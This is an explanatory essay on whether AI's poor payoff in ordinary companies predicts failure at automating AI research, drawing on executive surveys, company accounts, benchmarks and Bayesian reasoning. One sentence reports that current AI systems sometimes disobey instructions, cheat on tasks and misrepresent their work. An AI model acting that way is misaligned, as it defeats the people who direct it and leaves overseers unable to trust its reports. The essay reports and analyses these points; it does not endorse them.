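# Whether failures of AI in the broad economy predict failures at automating AI research

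## What is the argument about?

A few companies, known as AI labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They sell access to their models to other businesses, which use them to answer customers, draft documents and process paperwork. The labs also use the models themselves to help build better ones. This work, called AI research or AI R&D, consists of forming ideas, writing code, preparing data, running experiments, reading the results and choosing what to do next. In both settings, the models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

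Most companies outside the AI labs report small returns from AI so far. Within the labs, AI systems write most of the code, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and the labs mean to hand over more of the research as the models improve. Some writers treat the poor results in business as a forecast, and expect whatever holds AI back at a bank or a hospital to hold it back in the lab too. Others think AI research is a special case.

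### A research project and an insurance claim

Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the computation needed to run a language model. When the model processes a text, it compares every word with every other word. This operation, called attention, needs steeply more computation as the text gets longer. The researcher plans to use sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the others. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, showed eight AI researchers a task of this kind, and one of them had spent at least a month on variants of it.

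Having the idea takes little time, but turning it into code is slow because the researcher has to rewrite the attention step inside a large existing program and then debug it. All eight of Owen's interviewees stressed how long this part takes. The worst bugs produce mathematically wrong numbers without any error message.

The researcher then trains two small models on the same data, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse attention, and compares their error scores and running costs. Most AI research works this way, according to *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Researchers test an idea at small scale, then use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training, to estimate how it would perform at a larger scale. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only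 eight processors for a few days.

If the sparse model does worse, either the idea or the code is bad, and a researcher can't tell which from the score alone. One of Owen's interviewees worried about this with agents in particular, because a researcher whose agent reports that a method failed may not know whether to give up on the method or suspect the agent.

If the sparse model does well, the researcher repeats the test at larger sizes, since some methods behave differently there. This uses compute, the computing hardware and time available for training models and running experiments. A full training run can take three months or more, and somebody has to watch it to catch and fix problems as they develop. The lab then decides whether to put sparse attention into its next model, try another variant, or drop the idea and give the compute to a colleague's project. Making such choices well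 takes research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

A real lab has many more jobs than this. Denain, Kwon and Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, list over sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. (O\*NET is a database that describes about a thousand American occupations by their tasks.)

A householder files an insurance claim for a kitchen ruined by a burst pipe. The claims handler forms a first idea of what happened, checks the policy, and asks for photographs, a plumber's report and a repair estimate. The estimate is high, perhaps because the builder padded it or because the damage is worse than the photographs suggest. So the handler sends a surveyor, waits for the report, and then decides whether to pay in full, pay in part, refuse, or refer the claim to the fraud team.

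The two jobs have a lot in common. Both are done mostly on a screen, over days or weeks, in steps that depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil later work. Both also depend on tacit context, which is knowledge the job requires but nobody has written down where the worker, or the model, can read it. For example, the handler knows which surveyor always guesses low, and the researcher knows that a colleague tried something similar last spring and why it failed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the word "messy" for tasks with vague instructions, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with or no easy measure of success. It finds such tasks both in AI research and outside it.

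The jobs differ most in how soon the worker learns whether the work was any good. The researcher's small experiment returns an error score within hours or days. This is verifiable feedback, a quick, easily obtained and mostly trustworthy signal of whether a piece of work succeeded. A passed software test is another example. The handler gets no such feedback, since a wrongly paid claim may come to light in an audit months later, or never. The researcher's last decision also lacks it, because nobody can quickly test whether the compute would have done more good in the colleague's project.

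Evaluators also try to measure task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues estimate that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. A whole project like the one above takes weeks or months. Denain, Kwon and Ho point out that the tests behind the best-known time horizons leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

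### The inference from business to research

Set out in steps, the pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. AI disappoints in companies. Most firms that use it report little gain.
2. It disappoints because of weaknesses in the models. Their output is unreliable, they lose coherence on long tasks, and they lack tacit context.
3. AI research needs the abilities in which the models are weak.
4. So AI research will resist automation too, for as long as the weaknesses last.

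Some critics reject premise 1 because they think the gains are real but slow to appear in the accounts, or that surveys of executives are a poor way to detect them. Toner and colleagues call the evidence on productivity across the economy mixed, which is a weaker claim than the premise requires.

Premise 2 has different opponents, who blame the companies for the failures. They point to cautious managers, old software and a lack of time to reorganise work around the new tool. If they are right, the inference fails, because a badly run rollout at an insurer is not evidence of whether the model would succeed in a lab. Still, there is little doubt that the models have weaknesses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that leading systems handled some expert-level problems but struggled to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. How much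 of the disappointment those weaknesses explain is still an open question.

People who think AI research is an exception deny premise 3. They can argue that a researcher's job relies little on the abilities AI is weak in, or that it does rely on them but a lab can meet those demands by other means, such as easily run tests that catch an agent's mistakes. The first argument is hard to reconcile with what researchers told Owen in 2024. They named reliability, open-ended planning, long-context reasoning, deep reasoning and novelty as obstacles to automating their work, and some of these may also be obstacles in office work.

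One can also accept all three premises but think the conclusion matters little, because it holds only for as long as the weaknesses last, and that may not be very long. Chan and colleagues grant that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. But they also think the systems are improving so fast at AI research that full automation within a few years deserves serious attention.

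The argument also depends on what "automation" means. Denain, Kwon and Ho grade each research task from 0 to 5, where 3 means AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction and 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A sceptic can accept 3s and 4s for most of the tasks and still expect the 5s to come slowly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, see the obvious gap in end-to-end research, where a model takes a whole project from idea to checked result without human direction.

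### The exception and its opponents

Aschenbrenner's essay is an early and unusually blunt argument that AI research is an exception. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote in June 2024. Doubters had pointed to robotics and to laboratory work in biology as hard to automate. He replied that researchers at leading labs can do their jobs entirely virtually, and that those jobs are fairly straightforward compared with others. The researchers read the literature, think of new questions, run experiments, interpret the results, and repeat. He noted that some of the biggest advances of the previous decade were simple tricks or bug fixes. He thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, though he allowed that the last tenth of the job might be especially hard and add a couple of years.

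Virtual work cannot carry the argument alone, since handling an insurance claim is nearly as virtual. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, make a fuller case. Their group includes senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, who have a stake in the matter, alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They give four reasons why AI may well take over AI research before most other work:

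- The work is primarily digital, so an agent can reach most of what it needs through a computer.
- It has many clear measures of success. An agent can change something, test it and keep what helps, and a model can train on the record of which attempts succeeded. In biology the feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive.
- Automating it would give a lab a major edge over its competitors, which is a strong motive to spend money and talent on the problem.
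- The labs have unmatched data on their own workflows, and expertise in them. An insurer that wants a claims agent has to get its working knowledge across to an outside supplier. A lab is its own supplier.

Toner and colleagues describe something close to the last of these as a "dual advantage". Lab staff know their models well enough to give them suitable tasks. They also tend to develop and test new models with research in mind, because it is the use they know best.

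Of these reasons, digital form and clear measures are features of the work, while the competitive edge and the data come from the employer. Another industry with enough money and patience might acquire a similar edge and similar data.

The opposing claim is that AI can't automate AI research until its general weaknesses are fixed. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends premise 2. He argues that big companies make little use of AI because the models lack basic abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job, and not because management is stodgy. He is writing about white-collar work in general, and allows that the problem may be smaller in software engineering because so much of it is text. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, write specifically about AI labs. They expect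 faster progress on narrow tasks with checkable results, such as making models more efficient, but don't expect it to add up to broad self-improvement. Erdil and Barnett (2025) make the strongest claim, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that research jobs require agency, coherence over long stretches of work and coordination with other people, and that an AI with all of these abilities could already do most other jobs in the economy.

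### Why the answer matters

If the exception holds, AI could improve quickly with little effect yet on company accounts. A lab would automate its research and improve its models faster, but it might keep the best ones for its own use. Even the models it sold might lack the data needed for work in other industries, which is why Toner and colleagues think a lag is possible between automation inside the labs and effects outside them. They warn that a great acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until very large ones suddenly appear. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research compresses years of advances into months or less.

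If Erdil and Barnett are right, people will have plenty of warning before AI can take over research. They expect AI to automate ordinary jobs first, in successive waves disruptive enough for most people to notice.

The order in which AI becomes good at different kinds of work also affects how society could respond. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting and safety at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that when AI research is automated or nearly so, one extremely important factor is how good AI is at everything else. Progress that people had expected to take ten years or more might then arrive in a year or two. She would want society to move as much AI labour as possible from further AI research to protection against the next generations of models. That would be harder if AI research were an exception to AI's failures elsewhere, because models could be superb at AI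 research and still mediocre at much of the protective work.

The answer also affects which figures to watch. Cotra would like AI labs to report what share of their code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider compulsory, standardised reports on how far research automation has gone. Someone who trusts the inference from business to research could use payrolls and company accounts as a fairly good early warning.

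## Why has AI paid off so little in most companies?

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported that it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

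*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs over the same winter. On average, they estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. They also reported how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and headcount. Subtracting the percentage change in headcount from the percentage change in revenue gives the approximate gain in revenue per worker, which averaged only 0.6%. At least three quarters of the firms had gained nothing, and a minority pulled the average up.

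Many of these firms had hardly tried AI. More than 40% invested nothing in it in 2025. The median firm had 118 employees, and median spending on AI that year was $2,000, enough for about eight chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), a later summary of the survey by the same researchers, calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in American productivity growth probably has older causes.

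A firm that spends $2,000 a year on AI may not have used it enough to find out whether it can do the firm's work, or it may have tried AI and found it useless. The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

The US Census Bureau surveys a much larger sample, hundreds of thousands of businesses, and finds lower AI use. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that about 18% had used AI for any business purpose in the previous two weeks. 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. This is weak evidence about returns, because most of the businesses were not using AI and a firm can gain from a tool without hiring or firing anybody.

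### Company accounts and the 95% figure

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, puts AI's financial payoff outside tech at zero, based on company accounts. His note of 24 October 2026, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, compares the seven American technology giants with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index (Colliander, 2026, *Toppekonomen*). Inflation-adjusted revenue per employee is rising at the giants and roughly flat at the rest. Profit margins are close to 30% at the giants and 10% at the others, according to Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies*.

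Much of what AI might be doing for companies would not show up in their profit margins. If a company with a 10% margin uses AI to cut costs by 0.5% of revenue, its margin rises to 10.5%, a difference that a pay rise or a jump in fuel prices can easily hide. If its competitors save as much, they may all cut their prices, which passes the gain to customers. Margins also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, notes that health care margins have halved since 2015, a decline that began years before generative AI. His comparison also does not separate companies that use AI heavily from those that don't. The tech giants in it sell AI, or the computing power behind it, so their margins mostly show that selling it is profitable.

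The best-known figure in the debate comes from *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. *The GenAI Divide* reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and survey answers from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

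The 95% figure depends on what the researchers counted as success. It covers only AI tools built for a particular task, whether made in-house or bought. About 60% of the organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had one in production that users or executives said had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes the 40% that had never considered such a tool. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. General chatbots did not count towards the 5%, although about 40% of the organisations had deployed them.

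Critics also objected that the sample was small and hand-picked, that the results relied on impressions instead of financial accounts, and that NANDA had an interest in the conclusion because the report recommended the kind of agent technology the project was developing. The report warned that definitions of success might differ between organisations. It is decent evidence that company pilots often stalled in early 2025, but it can't support a precise failure rate, let alone one for the models on sale at the end of 2026.

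Newer figures from consultancies look similar and need the same care. Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, cites McKinsey's 2026 survey in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026). The survey found that 88% of organisations use AI in at least one part of the business, but only 6% credit it with an effect of more than 5% on operating profit. A firm that gained 3% would count among the other 94%, even though most finance chiefs would be very pleased with that gain.

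### Where AI does seem to pay

Customers are spending a great deal on AI. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion only at the end of the year. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output.

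Companies may buy AI without benefiting from it, because they are experimenting or afraid of being left behind. Slok reports that a growing number of large companies outside tech treat their AI bills as a drag on margins. He also cites data from the payments company Ramp, which according to Colliander show that AI spending is heavily concentrated in a small number of firms, mainly technology companies backed by venture capital. Those are among the firms whose daily work looks most like AI research. If AI sells best to them, the lack of financial gains at a supermarket chain is weak evidence about what AI can do in a lab. However, firms funded by investors can keep paying for a tool for quite a while before it has to produce a return.

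Controlled studies give better evidence that AI helps with particular kinds of work. Baslandze and colleagues cite two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer support staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that it raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. Cui and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials at three companies, giving only some software developers an AI coding assistant. Developers with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, although the estimate was imprecise and the effect varied a lot.

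A department can make gains of this size while the company's accounts barely change. If support staff make up 5% of a firm's workforce and become 15% more productive, the firm as a whole becomes about 0.75% more productive. That is near the average Baslandze and colleagues calculated from revenue and headcount, so the trials and the surveys are consistent with each other.

National statistics provide little evidence so far. The US national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effect indirectly from industry data. The paper's main model links AI to higher productivity, but the result weakens under different assumptions about timing.

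On balance, the premise that AI disappoints in companies is only partly right. Most firms have gained little from AI, but most have also made little use of it, and there are real gains in at least two kinds of work. One of these is writing software, which is also a large part of AI research.

### Three groups of causes

Suppose the insurer that handled the kitchen claim buys an AI agent to process claims and has gained nothing from it a year later. The cause may be *model weaknesses*, such as misreading repair estimates, repeating a mistake after a handler has corrected it, or not knowing which surveyor always guesses low.

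Or the agent may be good enough, but the company's own circumstances, or *firm features*, may keep it from making use of the agent. The policy records and the photographs are in separate old systems. The insurer is liable for a wrongful refusal, so a handler still rereads every file and the agent saves no time. Handlers who expect to lose their jobs to the agent have little reason to help it succeed.

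The agent may also have helped without the gain appearing in the figures, because of problems with *measurement and timing*. The handlers may settle claims in half the time, but if the insurer sells no more policies and keeps the same staff, revenue per employee doesn't change. Or the insurer may still be paying to retrain people and rebuild its procedures, and the savings will come later. Economists call this dip in measured productivity before a rise the productivity J-curve.

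Only model weaknesses apply directly to AI research, because the labs use the same models or similar ones. If an agent can't learn from a claims handler's corrections, it probably can't learn from a researcher's either. Problems with measurement and timing don't apply at all, because a delay before gains appear in an insurer's accounts has no bearing on whether a model can debug a training program.

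The obstacles that come from the firm itself may apply only partly to an AI lab. A lab has no forty-year-old policy database or insurance regulator, but it may keep the results of old experiments in scattered notes and chat threads. It may need someone to review an agent's code before using it in an expensive training run, and for security reasons it may not let agents see everything a researcher can see. Researchers might also be slow to hand over the work they like best. An untrained workforce, however, should be much less of a problem for a lab than for an insurer, if Toner and colleagues are right about how well lab staff know their own models.

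Models lack tacit context partly because firms don't write it down and partly because models can't pick it up on the job the way a new employee would. A lab could solve the problem either by writing more down or by building models that can learn on the job.

### What the studies can say about causes

Company accounts are weak evidence about causes, as Slok's explanations illustrate. In July 2026, he attributed the slow returns to regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing procedures, all of which are features of firms (Fortune, 2026). In October, looking at the same flat margins, he argued that business depends mostly on judgement and that AI does not understand responsibility, trust, culture or unwritten rules. Those are weaknesses of the models. Both explanations fit the margins, and so would a long J-curve.

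Baslandze and colleagues come closer to an answer, because they asked firms that had not invested in AI for their reasons, and allowed several answers. The most common reason, given by 42%, was that the technology was too immature, and 33% were uncertain what it could do. Another 36% said their workers lacked the training to use it, and the same share worried about privacy. Only 11% mentioned a lack of data. Firms therefore cited weaknesses in the technology and their own circumstances roughly equally. But because these firms had not invested in AI, executives who called it immature may have seen it fail or may only have read that it does.

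Lu blames organisations. In the McKinsey survey, the 6% with large profit effects were three times as likely as others to have redesigned their workflows from end to end, and only 21% of all users had done so. He concludes that the gap is not a technology deficit, but that doesn't follow from the numbers. A company where AI works well has more reason to rebuild its procedures around it, so success may have led to the redesign. Well-managed companies may also be better at both redesigning workflows and profiting from AI. Executives who spoke to the news site Axios give an account closer to Lu's. In Peck (2026), *AI's anti-change agents*, they describe companies that have given their workers AI tools but not yet figured out what to do next.

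NANDA's researchers blamed the tools more than regulation or a shortage of talent. They said most AI systems did not retain feedback, adapt to a company's circumstances or improve with use. Patel similarly complains that the models can't learn on the job. Of the studies here, NANDA's supports the pessimists most directly. But it is based on interviews, and managers whose pilots have failed have an obvious motive to blame the software.

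Some survey data also support the delay explanation. In each of the four sectors Baslandze and colleagues examined, the gain that finance chiefs reported for 2025 roughly equals the gain implied by their revenue and staffing forecasts for 2026. This could be because workers became faster in one year and the extra sales came in the next, or because finance chiefs are too hopeful about next year. Mark Ma, in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), reports that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. Repeating the finance chiefs' survey would help settle which explanation is right, by showing whether the 1.8% gain implied by their 2026 forecasts occurred.

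AI may need more time to pay off, as computers did. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth took about another decade to pick up. Messer, who founded an AI company, expects AI to take five to eight years. If this is even roughly right, we should have expected weak returns in 2025 however good the models were.

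Of the studies here, only the randomised trials cleanly separate any of the causes. Developers with and without the assistant worked for the same companies, under the same managers and with the same data, so the difference between them comes from the tool. If a tool helps developers in such a trial and the company still makes no more money, the explanation lies outside the model, at least for that task. But the trials tested only assistants that helped a person with short tasks, not agents working alone on long projects, where the pessimists expect the weaknesses to show.

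### How far should weak returns move a forecast?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives a rough way to assess the claim that today's model weaknesses would also block the automation of AI research. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

Someone undecided about the claim would start by giving it a probability of 50%. If it is true, the models have serious general weaknesses that most companies should be struggling with, so we might put the probability of weak company returns at 0.9. If it is false, weak returns are still quite likely, say 0.7, because old systems, cautious managers and accounts that are slow to show gains could produce them even with excellent models. The claim could also be false because the labs have found ways around weaknesses that still trouble everybody else, in which case companies would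 struggle just as much.

Now picture 200 possible worlds, 100 in which the claim is true and 100 in which it is false. Returns are weak in 90 of the worlds where it is true and in 70 of those where it is false. That makes 160 worlds with weak returns, and the claim is true in 90 of them, or about 56%. In symbols:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

So news of weak returns should raise an undecided person's confidence that the pessimists are right from 50% to 56%. Someone who began at 20% should move to about 24%, and someone who began at 80% to about 84%.

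More surveys add little evidence because they cover similar firms over the same period. Problems such as old databases that delay projects will lower the reported payoff in all of them. Five independent, equally strong surveys would together raise the belief from 50% to about 78%, but five overlapping ones would raise it less.

Evidence would help if it were much less likely when the claim is false than when it is true. The table gives some examples, each starting again from a 50% probability that the claim is true.

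| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak returns in most companies | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| AI fails in companies with tidy data, redesigned workflows and willing staff | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| AI fails in such companies at digital work with quick, reliable tests, done by expert users | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Strong returns in most companies | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |

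Ruling out features of the firm as the cause raises the figure only to 64%, because a lab might still get around weaknesses that make AI fail at a well-run insurer. The evidence becomes strong when the failing work also shares the supposed advantages of AI research. Suppose a software company with good tests and skilled engineers gave agents whole projects and got nothing useful back. That would be much stronger evidence that the labs will fail to automate AI research than poor results at any number of banks.

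Strong returns would be more informative than weak ones, because nearly everyone should have expected weak returns at this stage. If most companies began to make large profits from AI, an undecided person should drop to 25%, a much bigger change than the six points that weak returns justify.

Researchers could also get better evidence by testing models outside companies. They can give the same model a set of office tasks and a set of research tasks, with the same tools and all the files it needs, and compare its mistakes. This rules out company obstacles, such as old databases and nervous managers, as causes of failure.

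## Do models that fail at office work also fail at research work?

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading, allow a rough comparison between office work and research work. If the same weaknesses hold AI back in offices and in labs, models that do badly on office tasks should also do badly on research tasks.

Over the past few years, models that failed at office work have also failed at research work. But nearly any two AI benchmarks show the same pattern, and the reason has little to do with either kind of work.

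### The trap in comparing old models with new ones

Newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so their scores on two benchmarks rise together even if the skills involved are unrelated. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better.

The invented scores below show how misleading this can be.

| Model | Release year | Office score | Research score |
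|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 2024 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 2025 | 40 | 50 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 70 |
| F | 2026 | 70 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.92, where 1 is a perfect relationship, 0 is none and −1 is a perfect inverse one. But within each year, the model that is better at office work is worse at research. Subtracting each year's average from that year's scores removes the effect of the date, and the correlation falls to −1. The office score predicted the research score only because it roughly indicated how new the model was, so the model's release date would have predicted it just as well.

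Comparing models released around the same time is therefore more informative. But there are few leading models at any moment, and they are close in ability, so a lab's choice of training data, or luck on a handful of tasks, can easily hide a real connection between two skills.

Even a perfect correlation would not show how good the models are at either kind of work. If every model scored 40 points higher on research tasks than on office tasks, the office scores would still exactly predict how the models rank on research.

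### Is there one ability behind the scores?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This works because the scores are highly correlated, even across subjects that look unrelated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two possible explanations. AI companies may work on each subject separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure every new model improves on all of them. Or models may have an underlying general ability, a little like IQ in people.

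The two explanations differ on whether failure at office work predicts failure at AI research. If labs improve models one subject at a time, an agent's poor work on insurance claims may only mean that no lab has bought much data about them. Labs have plenty of data about their own research, so the failure would predict little. If the scores depend on a general ability, a model without enough of it for claims may well lack enough for research too. Epoch AI suggests this ability could be reasoning coherently over long stretches of text, which both jobs plainly need.

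Epoch AI also notes that its index closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, until METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. But both numbers rise with every generation of models, so the correlation may only reflect that shared trend.

Tasks that labs are unlikely to have trained for provide better evidence of a general ability. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, and they rebuild large programs from scratch nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. These skills clearly extend beyond the training data. But the tasks are highly structured, and Epoch AI considers it less clear how far the skills extend to work that is harder to check.

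Models released around the same time differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164, but trails it in software engineering by 164 to 167. These gaps are modest compared with the nine-point rise between two Google models that Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call a big jump. Epoch AI (2025) had already discussed a "Claudiness" factor in benchmark scores, named after Anthropic's Claude models.

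GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closest to directly comparing office work with research work. Its 206 tasks cover eleven fields, including finance, law, software engineering and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models released within weeks of each other and found Google's clearly behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's in almost every field. Biology was an exception, probably because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse more questions there. At this coarse level, models that are weaker at legal and financial work tend to be weaker at AI research tasks too.

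The pattern does not hold among the top models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at software engineering. Its lead is also small, at about six tasks if every task counts equally.

Current benchmarks of AI research mostly test software engineering and largely leave out how researchers come up with ideas and choose between them, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). A correlation between scores on office work and scores on these benchmarks would therefore mostly show a link between office work and programming. We would still not know whether a model that misjudges an insurance claim also misjudges which experiment should get the compute.

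I think this evidence shows at most that some general ability exists and that it separates strong models from clearly weaker ones. That ability does not determine which of two leading models is better at a particular job.

### A gap in level is different from a gap in growth

AI could be worse at office work than at research and still be improving equally fast at both. METR found a pattern like this in July 2025, when it used existing benchmarks to compare time horizons across kinds of task. The horizons differed by a factor of more than 100. In many kinds of coding and reasoning, the best models could do tasks that take people an hour or more. When they had to operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking, their time horizon was only about two minutes. Yet for most of the kinds of task METR compared, the horizon was doubling every two to six months.

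If two time horizons grow at the same rate, the gap between them is a delay:

delay = log₂(ratio of the two horizons) × doubling time

A skill with a two-minute horizon is about five doublings behind one with a one-hour horizon (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9). If both horizons double every four months, the weaker skill will reach one hour about 20 months after the stronger skill did.

If the two horizons grow at different rates, the ratio between them changes over time. Suppose the research horizon doubles every four months and the office horizon every eight. After two years, the research horizon would have grown 64-fold and the office horizon eightfold, so the ratio of the first to the second would be eight times what it was at the start, and it would keep growing.

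More recent figures suggest fast growth in both software and computer use, but they don't allow a clean comparison. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. These percentages can't be converted into a time horizon, but they suggest that computer use is no longer the glaring weakness it was in 2025.

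Estimates of growth also depend somewhat on which tasks are included, as METR (2026) warned about its own trend when it revised its task set. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take. A small difference in growth between office work and research could easily come from choices like these.

If agents' success at office work trailed their success at research by a steady delay, both sides could be right about what they see. Agents could still be failing at an insurer when a lab starts handing them whole research projects, and then succeed at the insurer two years later. The failures would come from real weaknesses in the models, but they would be a poor guide to when AI can take over research.

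### How well do models do ordinary work?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real projects from freelancing platforms, in 23 fields. One project was to build an interactive dashboard with data from the *World Happiness Report*. Human graders compare the agent's work with what a human freelancer delivered for the same project. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In almost half of the failures, the work was below professional quality, and in more than a third it was incomplete or malformed.

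Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post (2026) that current models were not close to automating real jobs. That was a fair reading of the results at the time. But the agents in that first round are now more than a year old, so the 2.5% measures AI in 2025 and should not be used in forecasts as a measure of today's models.

Models also score low on newer tests. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports a University of California, Berkeley study in which popular models scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries.

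A test of tax work shows more clearly what goes wrong. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives agents 50 sets of messy client records, totaling 1,789 files. Surge AI grades whether the agent's work meets a professional standard, which includes noticing problems the client didn't know to raise. In one case, a client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly found that she would qualify on either date for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would no longer qualify if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

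A careful researcher needs the same habit. An agent might compare ordinary and sparse attention exactly as instructed but leave out the fact that matters most, that one of the two models stopped training early. Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but its example is easy to check and the mistake is familiar.

Low percentages are hard to compare across benchmarks because they depend so much on the grading. By default, GDPx grades its finance and law tasks as all or nothing, so a model that met nine out of ten requirements on every task would score zero. If it got credit for each requirement, it would score 90%. So a model that scores 10% in law and 50% in software engineering isn't necessarily five times better at software.

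Epoch AI reviewed benchmarks of economically valuable work in February 2026. It expected progress on them to go along with economic usefulness, but found the tasks too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. Benchmark tasks usually come with the files collected and the question settled, which often takes much of the effort in a real job.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In an early trial, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial from October 2026. Its 11 tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got about as much background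 as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that this does not put them 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. If a human employee had handed in any of this work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

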